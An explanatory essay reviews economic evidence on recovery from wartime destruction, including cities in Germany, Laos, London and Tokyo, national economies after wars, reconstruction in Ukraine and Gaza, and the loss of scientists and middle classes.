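Suppose a bombed coal-mining city had 400,000 people in 1939 and was growing by 1 percent a year. At that rate it would have had about 600,000 people in 1980. If it had only 420,000, it would be 30 percent below its prewar trend, but the gap could be due to falling demand for coal rather than the bombing. A synthetic version of the city, which is a weighted average of undamaged cities, helps account for this by including another mining city. It might give a weight of 60 percent to a mining city that shrank by 5 percent over the period and 40 percent to a port that grew by 20 percent. The synthetic city's population in 1980 would be 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 1.20 = 1.05 times its 1939 level, or 420,000. The bombed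 city has the same population, so this comparison shows no lasting effect from the bombing.

The straight line can also overstate recovery. If the bombed city did reach 600,000 people, it would look fully recovered by that measure. But if similar undamaged cities had grown by 80 percent, it should have had 720,000, so it would still be 17 percent short.

In a preliminary draft titled *Mean Reversion of the German City System After WWII*, Nguyen (2019) builds such comparisons for West Germany. Since the war affected nearly every large German city, he took comparison cities from the United States, leaving out regions that developed late. He matched each German city to a mix of American cities on population (mostly between 1918 and 1939), access to rivers and the sea, and the number of coal workers in the area.

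The coal figures matter because mining in the Ruhr, Germany's main coal region, began to decline around 1960. Matching a Ruhr city only on its fast pre-war growth might pair it with American cities that had no coal and kept growing. The effects of coal's decline would then look like damage from the war.

*Mean Reversion of the German City System After the WWII Bombing* (Nguyen, Brakman and colleagues, 2024), the later version of this work, covers 53 West German cities. Between 50 and 70 percent of them returned to the path of their synthetic counterparts, and about as many cities gained as lost. If gains and losses were also balanced among the cities that did not return, roughly 15 to 25 percent of all 53 had a lasting loss.

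That is close to what *A Century of Shocks* implies. According to Nguyen, its published version found a lasting break in the growth of 17 cities, downward in 15 of them. The new method mainly adds cities that ended up larger than expected, which a straight line drawn through their pre-war growth would have missed.

Bombing is unlikely to make a city larger. The result probably reflects other things that happened to German cities after 1939, such as occupation, division and the arrival of millions of refugees, because a comparison with America includes their effects too. If the 2024 estimates also rest on American cities, they are more useful than the earlier ones for judging whether cities returned to a realistic path, but less useful for judging how much of the gap the bombs caused.

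The results also depend on how the researcher builds the comparison. The 2019 draft used nearly the same cities and found a permanent effect on most of them. The figure of 50 to 70 percent is more believable than a finding that every city recovered or that none did, but it isn't precise.

### When rebuilding overshoots

Normandy had been losing people for decades before the Allied landings of June 1944, and the fighting destroyed many of its towns. After the war its population began to grow. *After D-day?* (Chauvet, Francois and Lacroix, 2026) compares places within Normandy by how long the fighting there lasted. Places with longer combat grew more slowly at first, then caught up, and later exceeded their earlier population trend.

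The researchers attribute this to reconstruction. Using an inventory of all the region's homes 25 years after the war, they report in an earlier abstract of *After D-day?* that builders had replaced the lost homes with larger and better ones. This gave people a reason to move to the rebuilt towns.

This is the clearest case here of a place doing better than its prewar trend, but it does not show that Normandy gained from the battle. Some of the extra residents may have come from undamaged towns nearby, which would exaggerate the gap between the two groups. The study's population figures also leave out the cost of the new houses.

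In the earlier abstract, the pattern appears for the length of combat but not for bombing or civilian deaths. This is puzzling, because if destroyed housing led to better housing, we would expect the same pattern in heavily bombed towns. Perhaps long combat damaged whole towns so badly that the state rebuilt them from scratch, while bombed towns more often repaired what was left. This remains a guess without a separate measure of how much housing each town lost.

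### Laos and the bombs that did not explode

The evidence from Laos suggests that bombed places there did not recover. The United States secretly bombed the country from 1964 to 1973. *Apocalypse Laos*, by Riaño and Valencia, reports that American aircraft dropped more than 270 million cluster bombs, small explosives that scatter over a wide area, and that about a third failed to explode. That would have left some 90 million in the ground, and clearance teams have removed less than 1 percent of them.

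The same two economists wrote *Collateral Damage*, in which they divided Laos into 2,216 squares, each 10 kilometres across. There are no good figures for income in areas this small, so they used satellite images of light at night in 1993, 2003 and 2013. An extra standard deviation of bombing went with about a third less light, which they convert into 9.3 percent lower GDP per person. (The later version puts the loss at 7.1 percent.)

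Light is a crude measure of income in a country where many farmers use little electricity, but census data on more than 10,000 villages show a similar pattern. Villages with above-median bombing had lower spending, more poverty, worse access to electricity and water, and lower literacy. The bombed areas were also growing more slowly than the rest, while in Vietnam the heavily bombed provinces grew faster. The two countries therefore differ in both the size of the gap and the direction in which it was changing.

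Riaño and Valencia Caicedo use distance to American air bases outside Laos and distance to the hidden parts of the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the North Vietnamese supply route, as instruments for bombing. The trail is the less convincing instrument because it ran through remote country where armies also fought on the ground, and that country might have stayed poor without any bombs. They adjust for altitude, rough terrain and distance to the Vietnamese border, which removes some of this problem but perhaps not all.

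According to Smith's summary, another study of Laos (Yamada and Yamada 2021) looked at population density and night lights in villages four decades after the bombing, and found lasting harm in the north but none in the south. The Ho Chi Minh Trail ran through the south, so this result is hard to reconcile with an instrument based on the trail. There is decent evidence of lasting harm somewhere in Laos, but economists disagree about where.

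### How unexploded bombs prevent recovery

An unexploded bomb in a field lowers the harvest every year until someone removes it, whereas a bombed barn is a single loss that the farmer can start to repair the next day. Unexploded bombs also make rebuilding more dangerous, because building a road, a school or an irrigation channel means digging.

In the growth model, a bomb that explodes reduces capital (K) once, while an unexploded bomb acts more like a fall in productivity (A). A family with unexploded bombs in its field has the same tools and number of workers but produces less with them, and saving more does not remove the bombs.

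The effects in Laos seem to go beyond accidents and lost farmland. People who were young when the bombing began got about 5 percent less schooling than they otherwise would have. Those from bombed areas were also less likely to move elsewhere in the country and more likely to work in farming. Some of this might have happened without any unexploded bombs, since the war also closed schools and killed parents and teachers. Heavily bombed areas have more of every kind of damage, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm comes from unexploded bombs.

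According to Smith, Lin (2022) found that the lasting harm from bombing in Cambodia came from unexploded bombs on the most fertile land, which farmers could no longer safely use, rather than from the destruction itself. Bombs were less likely to explode in fertile soil, probably because it is softer. If the destruction had caused the lasting harm, the areas where most of the bombs exploded should have done worst instead.

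Fertile areas might have suffered more for other reasons, such as having more to lose, but this pattern is still better evidence than a simple link between bombs and poverty. Riaño and Valencia Caicedo also cite work showing large economic benefits from clearing landmines in Mozambique, as we would expect if buried explosives had been holding people back.

Vietnam has unexploded bombs too, and its most heavily bombed districts presumably have the most. Miguel and Roland lacked complete data on unexploded bombs, but any harm from them should still show up in the districts' poverty rates. They found that average bombing had no clear effect on those rates, so unexploded bombs do not always keep a whole district poor.

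Several differences might explain why Laos did worse:

- Vietnam directed extra state investment to its heavily bombed provinces in the early 1980s. Nothing in the research on Laos suggests an effort on that scale.
- Vietnam's economy grew fast in the 1990s, which gave people in damaged districts other work and somewhere to sell their goods. In Laos, bombing went with less migration and more dependence on farming.
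- The Laos study uses smaller areas than Vietnam's districts, which makes it easier to detect harm that is severe but local.

No one has tested these against each other. The contrast may also be smaller than it looks, because the Vietnamese results do not rule out a loss of several percent and the Laos estimates are not much larger than that.

### Neighbourhoods inside recovered cities

A city can regain its population even if its bombed streets change permanently. German bombs and missiles seriously damaged about 17 percent of the built-up area in the County of London, which then covered most of the city. In *Neighborhood Effects*, Redding and Sturm (2024) combined maps of the damage to each building with later records for 9,041 small areas of about 125 households each.

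East London was poorer than west London and suffered more bombing, so a simple comparison across the city would be misleading. Researchers therefore compared areas within the same kilometre-wide hexagon. Inside these hexagons, damage was unrelated to pre-war property values or residents' incomes. Most of the bombing took place at night, when crews could not tell one street from the next.

Between 1995 and 2020, homes in areas of London that the war had completely destroyed sold for 11 to 16 percent less than homes in undamaged areas nearby. The 11 percent figure adjusts for the type of property. (Redding and Sturm give the 16 percent figure as 18 percent because they use log points.) In 2001, the share of high-income residents was 4 percentage points lower in destroyed areas, and the share of low-income residents was 6 points higher. Each of these groups made up about a fifth of London's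 population.

The bombed areas fell in status mainly because council housing, which local government owns and lets, replaced the old houses. Britain was short of money, materials and homes after the war, and more than 80 percent of the new homes in the County of London up to the end of the 1970s were council housing. Status fell about as much in areas that had been rich before the war as in poor ones, which fits this explanation better than one based on the houses that were lost.

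Undamaged areas also ended up with property values 7 to 8 percent lower if everything within 100 metres of them was destroyed. Destruction more than 300 metres away had no clear effect.

The lasting difference in London was in who lived where, and not all of it was damage the city failed to repair. Council housing gave homes to families who badly needed them, and a lower price per home benefits buyers.

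The firebombing of Tokyo destroyed the homes of about 2.5 million people. Smith, Harada and Ito measured the damage from aerial photographs taken afterwards. Modest gaps lasted for decades, including differences in unemployment, occupation, education and how long residents stayed. Smith suggests that they may have lasted because the government never set up a programme to compensate air-raid victims and rebuilding started slowly.

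London's bombed areas changed partly because the state rebuilt so much of them, and Tokyo's perhaps because the state rebuilt so little. Evidently, neither public rebuilding nor leaving people to rebuild for themselves guarantees that a neighbourhood regains its old character.

A city can recover fully despite these lasting differences. Suppose two streets have 100 households each, and 20 in each street are well off. Bombs destroy one street, and after rebuilding it has 18 well-off households while the other has 22. The gap is 4 percentage points, as in London, but the city still has 40 well-off households. Comparing the two streets also suggests that the bombed one lost 4 well-off households, when it lost 2 and the other gained 2.

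For the same reason, these studies can't show whether London or Tokyo as a whole became poorer. They also don't follow the families who lived in the bombed streets, many of whom ended up elsewhere.

The table lists the results for all these places. The results measure different things, so a loss of population share in Germany is not directly comparable with a loss of income in Laos.

| Place | Unit | Measure | Years | Result |
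|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 79 cities | Share of population | 1946–63 | About half of the loss regained |
| East Germany | 21 cities | Share of population | 1946–64 | No detectable recovery |
| West Germany | 62 cities | Relative size | 1925–99 | Hard-hit cities generally stayed lower in the ranking |
| West Germany | 53 cities | Population against synthetic cities | Long run after the war | 50–70% returned to path |
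| Normandy | Places within the region | Population | 20th century | Short-run loss, then above trend |
| Laos | 2,216 grid squares | Night lights | 1993–2013 | GDP per person 7–9% lower per standard deviation of bombing |
| Laos | Villages | Population density, night lights | About 40 years later | Lasting harm in the north, none found in the south |
| Cambodia | Local communities | Economic development | Long run after the war | Lasting harm where fertile land holds unexploded bombs |
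| London | 9,041 small areas | House prices | 1995–2020 | 11–16% lower after complete destruction |
| Tokyo | Neighbourhoods | Jobs, education, local associations | Decades later | Slightly worse where damage was heaviest |

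## Do whole countries recover, and would the whole world?

National economies usually recover most of what they lose in a war, often within about a decade of the fighting, though the average country is still well behind five years after a civil war. There is no such record for the world as a whole, and in every recovery economists have measured, other places were intact and could send food, money, goods or people.

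### Did the losers of the world wars catch up?

The political scientists A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler gave the best-known answer in *The Costs of Major Wars* (1977). They projected each country's pre-war growth into the years after the world wars and measured how far actual output fell short. The defeated countries fell far behind at first, then grew unusually fast and returned to their projected path after 15 to 20 years. Organski and Kugler called this the phoenix factor. It is a stronger result than a bombed city regaining its rank within its country, because a city can do that even if the whole country has become poorer.

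*The economic consequences of war* (Chupilkin and Kóczán, 2022) points out that studies of this kind relied on small samples and often compared each country with its own earlier trend. As with the German cities, that comparison can overstate a recovery. If growth was slow in the 1930s and fast everywhere after 1945, a country could regain its old trend and still be far behind a similar country that had escaped the damage.

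The countries were also mostly industrial. *Demographic and Economic Consequences of Conflict* (2013) repeated the analysis for the most severe international and civil wars after 1920. All the countries made up their population losses, but their economic results varied, and the strongest recoveries were in the most developed countries. Vietnam was among the world's fifteen poorest countries in 1976, so we can infer little about what to expect there from West Germany's experience.

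### What an average war costs

Newer studies cover many more wars. *The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) counts 694 cases since 1870 in which a war began on a country's own soil. About a third were wars between states. Only 220 of the cases have figures for both population and consumer prices. The researchers compared each economy with its pre-war trend and scaled the results to a war in which the dead, wounded, missing and captured equal 2 percent of the population, about the average in their data.

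In such a war, output is nearly 10 percent below trend after four years and about 5 percent below after eight. It recovers completely after about twelve years. Joining these points with straight lines gives a total shortfall of about 60 percent of a year's output.

The wars varied widely in severity. In the median war, casualties were only 0.15 percent of the population, which would mean an output loss of less than 1 percent if output fell in proportion to casualties. A few wars were many times worse than the average. The headline estimate also fell from 30 percent in Federle and colleagues' June 2024 draft to 20 percent in their September 2024 draft, which covered only wars between states. Part of the later drop probably comes from adding civil wars, which tend to have fewer casualties, so that part doesn't show that wars do less harm than people thought.

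Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a failing economy can start a civil war. In the data, growth was already slowing before civil and colonial wars, but not before wars between states. Federle and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only wars between states, leaving out six that a short-run economic crisis may have helped to cause. The results were almost the same.

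Chupilkin and Kóczán took a different approach. For each country at war they built a synthetic version out of countries at peace, as other economists did for Kobe. They collected almost 400 wars, although the main income estimates use 133 cases with complete data, each case being one country in one war. The two studies start the clock at different moments, so their results need lining up:

| | Federle and colleagues | Chupilkin and Kóczán |
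|---|---|---|
| Compared with | The country's own pre-war trend | A weighted average of countries at peace |
| Measure | Total output | Income per person |
| Early loss | Nearly 10%, four years after the war starts | Over 7 points, one year after it ends |
| Later loss | About 5%, eight years after it starts | Five years after it ends, about 2 points (interstate) or 10 (civil) |
| Full recovery | About 12 years after it starts | Not measured |

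Income per person overstates the recovery because total income is divided among fewer people. Five years after a war on their own territory, countries had about 4 percent fewer people and 9 percent less physical capital than their synthetic versions. The EBRD's *Transition Report 2022-23*, from the development bank where both authors work, puts the capital gap at 12 percent and adds that populations are often still significantly smaller after 25 years.

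A country with 2 percent less income per person and 4 percent fewer people produces about 6 percent less in total. This is close to the 5 percent loss that Federle and colleagues found, and because the average war lasts three years, the two figures describe about the same stage. The agreement is encouraging for interstate wars, but for civil wars the synthetic comparison gives a considerably larger lasting loss.

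In a further test, Chupilkin and Kóczán looked for lasting losses one country at a time. Of the countries that had a war on their territory, 22 percent had a statistically detectable loss of income five years later, and 11 percent were also growing more slowly. Lasting losses of income were more common among losers (27 percent) than winners (7 percent). A loss has to be fairly large to stand out in a single country's data, so the true shares are probably higher. (The paper's text has lasting losses as more common after interstate wars than civil ones, but its own figures are 10 percent and 23 percent.)

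### Vietnam and its neighbours

Miguel and Roland estimate that Vietnam's bombed districts were no poorer than the rest of the country by 2005. But Vietnam's income per person that year was $3,256, only 38 percent of Thailand's $8,666 and 20 percent of Malaysia's $16,481.

These facts are consistent, because comparing districts can't detect a loss they all shared. If the war had halved income in every district, average income would be $3,256 instead of $6,512, but the bombed districts would still have recovered fully relative to the others.

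We can't conclude from the income gap that this happened. For the war to explain the whole gap with Thailand, it would have to have cut Vietnam's income by 62 percent, more than three times the 18 percent that Mueller estimated for an average civil war. If the loss was 18 percent, Vietnam's income without the war could have been about $3,970, still less than half of Thailand's. Vietnam's war was far more destructive than average, so the true loss could be well above 18 percent, but nobody knows by how much.

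Much else held Vietnam back. The government collectivised farms and planned the economy until the reforms of the late 1980s, fought in Cambodia and against China, and faced an American trade embargo until 1994. Some of these resulted from the war, and whether to include their effects in the losses it caused depends on what we want to know. The neighbours are imperfect comparisons too. Malaysia was already much richer when the heavy bombing began. Thailand hosted American air bases during the war, and the spending that came with them may have raised its income, which would make Vietnam's loss look larger than it was.

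### Peace, aid, trade and undamaged regions

Japan and West Germany rebuilt in favourable conditions. The fighting ended and did not resume, the United States sent aid, world trade expanded, and large parts of both countries were undamaged. Because these conditions occurred together, nobody can measure precisely how much each one contributed, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

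**Peace** matters most for recovery. According to Chupilkin and Kóczán, 58 percent of civil wars are followed by another war within six years, and only about 23 percent of all wars are followed by at least 25 years of peace. Their estimates exclude wars that came within five years of another, so they measure recovery only in countries that had a break from war. Conflicts that ended in stalemate or continued at a lower level left a detectable loss of income in 23 percent of cases, about three times the share for countries that won.

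**Aid** gets more credit than its size justifies. Under the Marshall Plan, the United States gave western Europe about $13 billion between 1948 and 1952, roughly 2 percent of the recipients' income a year. In the growth model used earlier, if bombing has destroyed half the capital stock, investing an extra 2 percent of output for four years raises the stock by about 4 percent and output by only 1.4 percent. Britain received more than twice as much as West Germany but grew much more slowly in the 1950s. The economists Bradford De Long and Barry Eichengreen concluded in *The Marshall Plan* (1993) that the money paid for too little investment to speed up growth much. They thought it did more by encouraging governments to free their markets and stabilize their finances.

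The model leaves out some effects of aid. A country without dollars could not buy American grain or coal, and factories could not run without coal. American food shipments to Germany and Japan just after the war presumably also saved lives, regardless of their effect on growth.

**Trade** probably helped more, though the best evidence is indirect. West German cities grew slowly after the country's division cut them off from their customers. War also reduces trade. Federle and colleagues found that exports and imports each eventually fell by about 3 percent of pre-war GDP in countries with fighting on their soil. But for most of the first eight years, imports held up better than exports, so these countries were drawing on goods that the rest of the world produced.

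**Undamaged regions** speed up recovery by supplying capital and people. In the earlier example, a damaged district with nine intact neighbours could catch up in a few years. If all ten had lost half their capital, closing half the gap would have taken about 13 years. Something similar applies between countries. In the data of Federle and colleagues, a country has a 6 percent chance of a war on its soil in a given year, so a ruined country has normally had many intact ones to trade with. Even in 1945, the world's largest economy, the United States, was undamaged.

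Recovery was still slow by some measures. Chupilkin and Kóczán cite research showing that the capital stocks of France, Germany and Italy were 20 to 40 percent lower after the Second World War than in 1939, and took another 20 to 25 years to return to their pre-war trend.

### What Ukraine and Gaza have to rebuild with

The World Bank, the United Nations and the European Union have assessed the destruction in Gaza and, with the Ukrainian government, in Ukraine. They count damage (the value of destroyed buildings and equipment) separately from losses, such as lost production and disrupted services. The Ukrainian figures below come from the United Nations summary, which runs to December 2025, except the housing figure, which comes from *World Bank raises Ukraine’s reconstruction needs estimate to $588 billion*. The Gaza figures come from the United Nations' *Final Gaza Rapid Damage and Needs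 Assessment*, which covers 24 months of conflict.

| | Ukraine | Gaza |
|---|---|---|
| Physical damage | $195.1 billion | $35.2 billion |
| Economic and social losses | $666.7 billion | $22.7 billion |
| Recovery needs over ten years | $587.7 billion | $71.4 billion |
| Housing | 14% of homes damaged or destroyed | About 372,000 homes damaged or destroyed |

Ukraine's losses are more than three times its physical damage, so replacing every building would not undo most of the cost. In Gaza the damage is larger than the losses, probably because Gaza's economy was so small to begin with that even an 84 percent drop in output was worth less than the physical damage.

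Ukraine has some of what Japan and West Germany had. Its government still functions and is planning public investment for 2026. The damage is heaviest near the front and in the big cities, so other regions can supply workers and goods. Foreign lenders are also involved. Bjerde (2026) promised the World Bank's continued support in *Remarks World Bank Managing Director of Operations Anna Bjerde at Launch*.

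Ukraine was still at war when Bjerde spoke in February 2026. The war was entering its fifth year, and the estimated cost of reconstruction had risen from $524 billion to $588 billion in a year. That is nearly three times Ukraine's 2025 GDP, so spreading it over ten years would take almost 30 percent of that GDP every year. No country could easily save that much while fighting a war, and aid as large relative to income as the Marshall Plan would cover about a fifteenth of that annual cost.

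Ukraine's income was already below its earlier path when the full-scale invasion began. In *The Economic Costs of Hybrid Wars*, Bluszcz and Valente (2022) used a synthetic Ukraine to estimate that the fighting in the eastern Donbas region had reduced the country's income per person by an average of 15.1 percent between 2013 and 2017. If Ukraine returned to its pre-invasion income of 2021, it would probably still be below the path it was on before 2014.

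Gaza lacks almost all of these conditions. A ceasefire was in place, but 449 more Palestinians were killed between the start of the ceasefire and mid-January 2026, according to the full assessment by the World Bank, United Nations and European Union (2026). There were new governing bodies, including an international Board of Peace and a committee of Palestinian administrators, but their roles still had to be defined, so it is unclear who could settle a property dispute or approve a new street plan.

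Gaza also has little undamaged territory to draw on. Nearly all its schools are damaged or destroyed, and more than half its hospitals do not function. Survivors of Hiroshima could walk to villages that had food, whereas Israel restricted the movement of people and goods in and out of Gaza throughout the war. The assessment puts needs for the first eighteen months at $26.3 billion. Donors had pledged $17 billion through the Board of Peace, but Common Dreams, a left-wing American news site, wrote in April 2026 that only a tiny fraction had reportedly arrived. The full $17 billion would cover less than a quarter of the ten-year total.

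The fifteen years that Japanese cities took to recover are no basis for estimating how long either place will need, because that recovery began after the war ended, in a country with one recognised government and many cities that bombers had barely touched.

### From Hiroshima to civilisation

The philosopher William MacAskill draws a much broader conclusion from bombed cities. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he thinks a catastrophe that killed most people would probably not end civilisation for good, and Hiroshima is one of his main examples. Parts of the city had electricity again within a day, and a streetcar line was running within three days. The population was back to its old size in about a decade.

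The inference is roughly as follows. Hiroshima suffered about as much destruction as any city ever has, and its survivors restored services and rebuilt instead of remaining in disorder. There is no reason to think they were unusual in this, so the survivors of a worldwide catastrophe would probably rebuild too.

Besides citing Hiroshima, MacAskill points out that if 99 percent of people died, about 80 million would remain, many more than were alive when farming began. They would inherit libraries, tools, scrap metal, and crops and animals that farmers had bred over thousands of years.

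He draws on research by Luisa Rodriguez, who asked a narrower question in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* (2020). She considered catastrophes that kill 50, 90 and 99.99 percent of people, and thought extinction unlikely even in the last case, which would leave about 800,000 alive. One reason is that the dead leave their supplies behind. If the world's stores held enough food for three months and 1 percent of people survived, the same food would last them 25 years. (Most of it would spoil long before that, but they would have time to learn to farm.)

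Rodriguez has also argued that the survivors would probably rebuild, but the 2020 essay explicitly does not address whether they might stagnate instead. Its case for survival is therefore stronger than its case for recovery. A few hundred thousand people could live by farming for a very long time without building another power station.

### If nowhere is undamaged

The obvious objection to generalizing from Hiroshima is that the rest of Japan helped it recover. The city held about 350,000 people, or half a percent of the country's population. The countryside fed the survivors, and newcomers did much of the rebuilding. A worldwide catastrophe would leave no outside region to provide food or newcomers.

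If Hiroshima had lost 40 percent of its people and then been sealed off, it could have grown only through births. Even at a fast 2 percent a year, it would have needed 26 years to regain its old population. At the same rate, a world that had lost 99 percent of its people would need about 230 years. The real Hiroshima could also get medicines and electrical equipment from factories elsewhere.

One reply is that having no outside world to help would slow recovery but not prevent it. In the standard growth model, an economy's own savings are enough to return it to its old path. MacAskill is asking about the very long run, so a recovery that takes 230 years still counts for his purposes. This is a fair answer, but it loses most of the support from Hiroshima, because the city's rebound was impressive for its speed, which depended partly on help from elsewhere.

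The reply also fails if the survivors end up in a poverty trap. Migration can't rescue a country that is below the threshold on average, or a world in the same position. The danger depends on what the catastrophe destroys. A pandemic that killed half of all people would leave each survivor with twice as much land and equipment, which would push them away from the trap. A nuclear war that destroyed equipment and darkened the sky could push them towards it.

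Another reply is that few catastrophes would strike everywhere equally. A nuclear war between northern powers might leave the buildings of Australia, New Zealand and Argentina standing. But these countries are a small part of the world economy, and their own economies would still suffer. Federle and colleagues found that when a war breaks out in a country whose exports are worth 3 percent of a trading partner's GDP, the partner's output falls by about 2 percent relative to trend. Losing most of the world's exporters at once would do far more harm, even without any effect on the climate.

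Some societies have developed without outside help. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, so survivors who had lost it could probably do so again. But the Industrial Revolution began only once, and we can't judge from a single case whether it was likely. It also relied on easily mined coal, and MacAskill himself worries that if we burn the rest, a later society would find it harder to industrialise.

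He also discusses the Black Death, which is a closer comparison to a worldwide disaster than Hiroshima because it struck much of Asia and North Africa as well as Europe, leaving little outside help. It killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century. Europe's population took roughly two centuries to recover, but its economy did not collapse, and wages rose because the survivors had more land each. However, the plague left fields, tools and buildings intact, and most Europeans grew their own food. Hiroshima did lose its buildings, but it had the rest of Japan to help it. No modern economy has lost most of its people and most of its equipment everywhere at once.

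## Do lost people and knowledge return as fast as buildings?

Lost people and knowledge usually don't return as fast as buildings, at least when the people are hard to replace. The best direct comparison comes from German and Austrian universities, which lost scientists to Nazi persecution from 1933 and buildings to Allied bombs about a decade later. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) found that losing a tenth of its scientists harmed a department's research about four times as much as losing a tenth of its facilities, and that only the loss of scientists had a lasting effect.

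More ordinary skills can return within a generation if people remain to teach them or newcomers bring them. But children who miss school during a war often never make up the lost schooling, even if their city recovers.

### Two losses in the same universities

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included university staff. Some departments lost nobody, but others, such as mathematics at Göttingen, lost many of their best people, including Emmy Noether and Richard Courant. The bombing was also uneven, but followed a different pattern from the dismissals.

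Waldinger followed physics, chemistry and mathematics departments from the 1920s to 1980. He compared changes in research output between departments that had lost many scientists and those that had lost few, and between departments with damaged and undamaged buildings. Neither kind of loss had much to do with a department's prospects, because the government dismissed scientists for their ancestry or politics, and bomber crews aimed at cities rather than laboratories. However, the dismissals hit some of the strongest departments hardest. If those departments were at a peak and would have declined anyway, the estimates exaggerate the harm.

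Waldinger estimated that losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10 percent of its physical capital reduced it by 0.05. If output follows a bell curve, the loss of scientists would move a middle-ranked department to the 42nd percentile, and the loss of capital would move it to the 48th.

Waldinger found that losing a given percentage of a department's scientists did four times as much short-run harm as losing the same percentage of its buildings. If the effects grow in proportion to the loss, destroying 40 percent of the buildings does as much harm as dismissing 10 percent of the scientists, and bombs often destroyed a large share of a university. People also matter more than equipment in most kinds of production. In the growth model used earlier, losing 10 percent of workers lowers output by 6.8 percent,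 while losing 10 percent of capital lowers it by 3.5 percent, so we should expect a ratio of about two to one even in an ordinary economy.

The difference in duration matters more here. The bombed departments recovered, while those that had lost scientists were still behind decades later. In the growth model, a one-off loss of workers has no permanent effect on output per worker, so the model alone can't explain why these departments stayed behind for so long.

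### Why the departments stayed behind

Part of the reason is that the best scientists were hard to replace. A university could order a new microscope, but few people in the world could do Noether's work in algebra, and most of them already had jobs. Waldinger found that losing star scientists reduced output far more than losing others, because stars attract other successful scientists.

Suppose a strong candidate accepts a department's offer 60 percent of the time if a star works there and 30 percent of the time if not. Over ten vacancies, the department with the star hires six strong candidates on average, and the other hires three. Those hires then affect who accepts later offers, so the gap can outlast the careers of everyone involved. The same mechanism might have kept Hiroshima's shopkeepers away from the old centre if they had lost confidence in its future, as candidates did with the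 department that has no star.

Training also passes from person to person. In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger found that doctoral students whose departments had lost eminent professors were less likely than other students to publish their dissertation in a leading journal or to become full professors. But in *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), he found no evidence that scientists who kept their jobs published less after losing good colleagues. The lasting harm therefore seems to have come through recruitment and teaching rather than through the loss of daily contact with good colleagues.

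As with Vietnam's districts, comparing departments can't show how much Germany lost as a whole. The comparison overstates the loss if physicists who turned down Göttingen went to Munich instead, and it leaves out any harm that all departments shared, such as foreign scientists' reluctance to work under the Nazis.

Much of the knowledge survived elsewhere because many of the dismissed scientists emigrated. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) found that American patenting rose by 31 percent in the émigré chemists' fields, relative to the fields of other German chemists. A disaster that killed the same people would have been worse for the world, though its effect on Göttingen might have been much the same.

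### Some equipment is also hard to replace

Evidence from accidents suggests that losses of buildings and equipment are not always easy to recover from. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021), by economists at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, examines 111 fires, explosions, floods and similar events at research institutions. It finds that scientists who lost specialised physical capital suffered a substantial and persistent fall in output.

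Specialised capital here means things scientists had built up for their own research. A biologist whose freezer fails can buy another the same week, but the samples in it may have taken twenty years to collect. Losing them is more like losing knowledge, even though they are physical objects.

These results are compatible with Waldinger's. He measured whole departments over decades, long enough for a department to replace a scientist whose work had burned or for the scientist to change subject, while the accident study follows individual scientists. The four-to-one ratio could also be lower today because research has changed since the 1940s. Physicists who need a particle accelerator may depend on their equipment much more than the mathematicians of Göttingen did.

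### Professors and bricklayers

Elite scientists are probably among the hardest people to replace, because a few scientists produce a large share of the important results. By contrast, the best bricklayer in a city lays perhaps twice as many bricks as an average one, so a city that loses its best bricklayer can hire two others to do the same work.

Most trades can also rebuild their numbers quickly as long as some skilled workers survive. If each experienced electrician can train one apprentice every three years, and there are enough willing recruits, the number of electricians doubles every three years. A city that has lost half its electricians recovers in three years, and one that has lost 90 percent needs about ten years, because growing tenfold takes 3.3 doublings. Even if only one in a thousand survived, recovery would take ten doublings, or thirty years. If training takes ten years,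 as it can for a surgeon, recovering from a 90 percent loss takes about 33 years.

In practice, the first few survivors would have urgent repairs to do and less time to teach. The apprentices would also have less experience than the people they replaced. But bombing rarely killed more than a few percent of a city's workers, so training time can't have been much of an obstacle for most ordinary trades in Japan and Germany.

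### Russian cities after the Holocaust

The murder of a whole professional class is a different matter. Acemoglu, Hassan and Robinson studied 278 Russian cities in *Social Structure and Development*. Germany or its allies occupied 76 of them during the Second World War. In occupied Soviet territory, Nazi units and their collaborators systematically murdered Jews who had not managed to flee. Before the war, 67 percent of Jews in Russia had white-collar jobs, compared with about 15 percent of other people, so the killing removed many more doctors, teachers, traders and managers than the same number of deaths spread across the whole population would have.

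There are no figures for how many Jews were murdered in each city, so Acemoglu and colleagues use the Jewish share of each city's population in 1939. They test whether a larger share was associated with slower later growth in occupied cities than in unoccupied ones. This works if the Jewish share would otherwise have had the same relationship with growth in both groups of cities. The average occupied city was 2 percent Jewish.

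The table shows the estimated effect on city size in 1989. The coefficient is the change in log population for each extra percentage point in the Jewish share of residents in 1939. The last column applies it to the average occupied city.

| Cities compared | Coefficient (standard error) | Implied loss of population |
|---|---|---|
| All 278 | −0.068 (0.027) | 13% |
| All 278, giving large cities more weight | −0.043 (0.023) | 8% |
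| All except Derbent | −0.199 (0.055) | 33% |
| Only the 76 occupied cities | −0.025 (0.014) | 5% |

The gap also grew. By the first row's method, the implied loss rose from 7 percent in 1959 to 10 percent in 1970. In Japan, by contrast, bombed cities closed most of their gap within twenty years.

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that losing their middle class changed how these cities developed. The Communist Party usually recruited its local officials from the middle class, and Soviet planners tended to base a city's next allocation on what it had already achieved. A city that lost its engineers in 1942 might therefore have received fewer factories in 1950 and fewer still in 1960.

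They also found worse outcomes after communism. In occupied cities, an extra percentage point of Jewish residents before the war was associated with an 11 percent higher vote share for communist candidates in 1999 (for instance, 31 percent instead of 28). They interpret this as weaker support for reform. Average wages in 2002 also seem to have been lower, but in most versions of the test the difference is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

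### Did the loss of a middle class cause the gap?

Acemoglu and colleagues call their results correlations and say they cannot rule out another cause. They found no clear sign that the affected cities were already growing more slowly between 1926 and 1939, which makes an earlier slowdown a less likely explanation. Adjusting for the wartime transfer of defence factories to the east had little effect on the result.

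But the estimates vary widely. Leaving out a single city, Derbent, nearly triples the coefficient. Derbent had a large Jewish community and Germany never occupied it, so it strongly affects the regression's baseline. Comparing only occupied cities seems safest because they share the experience of occupation, but this gives the smallest estimate, and its margin of error just includes zero.

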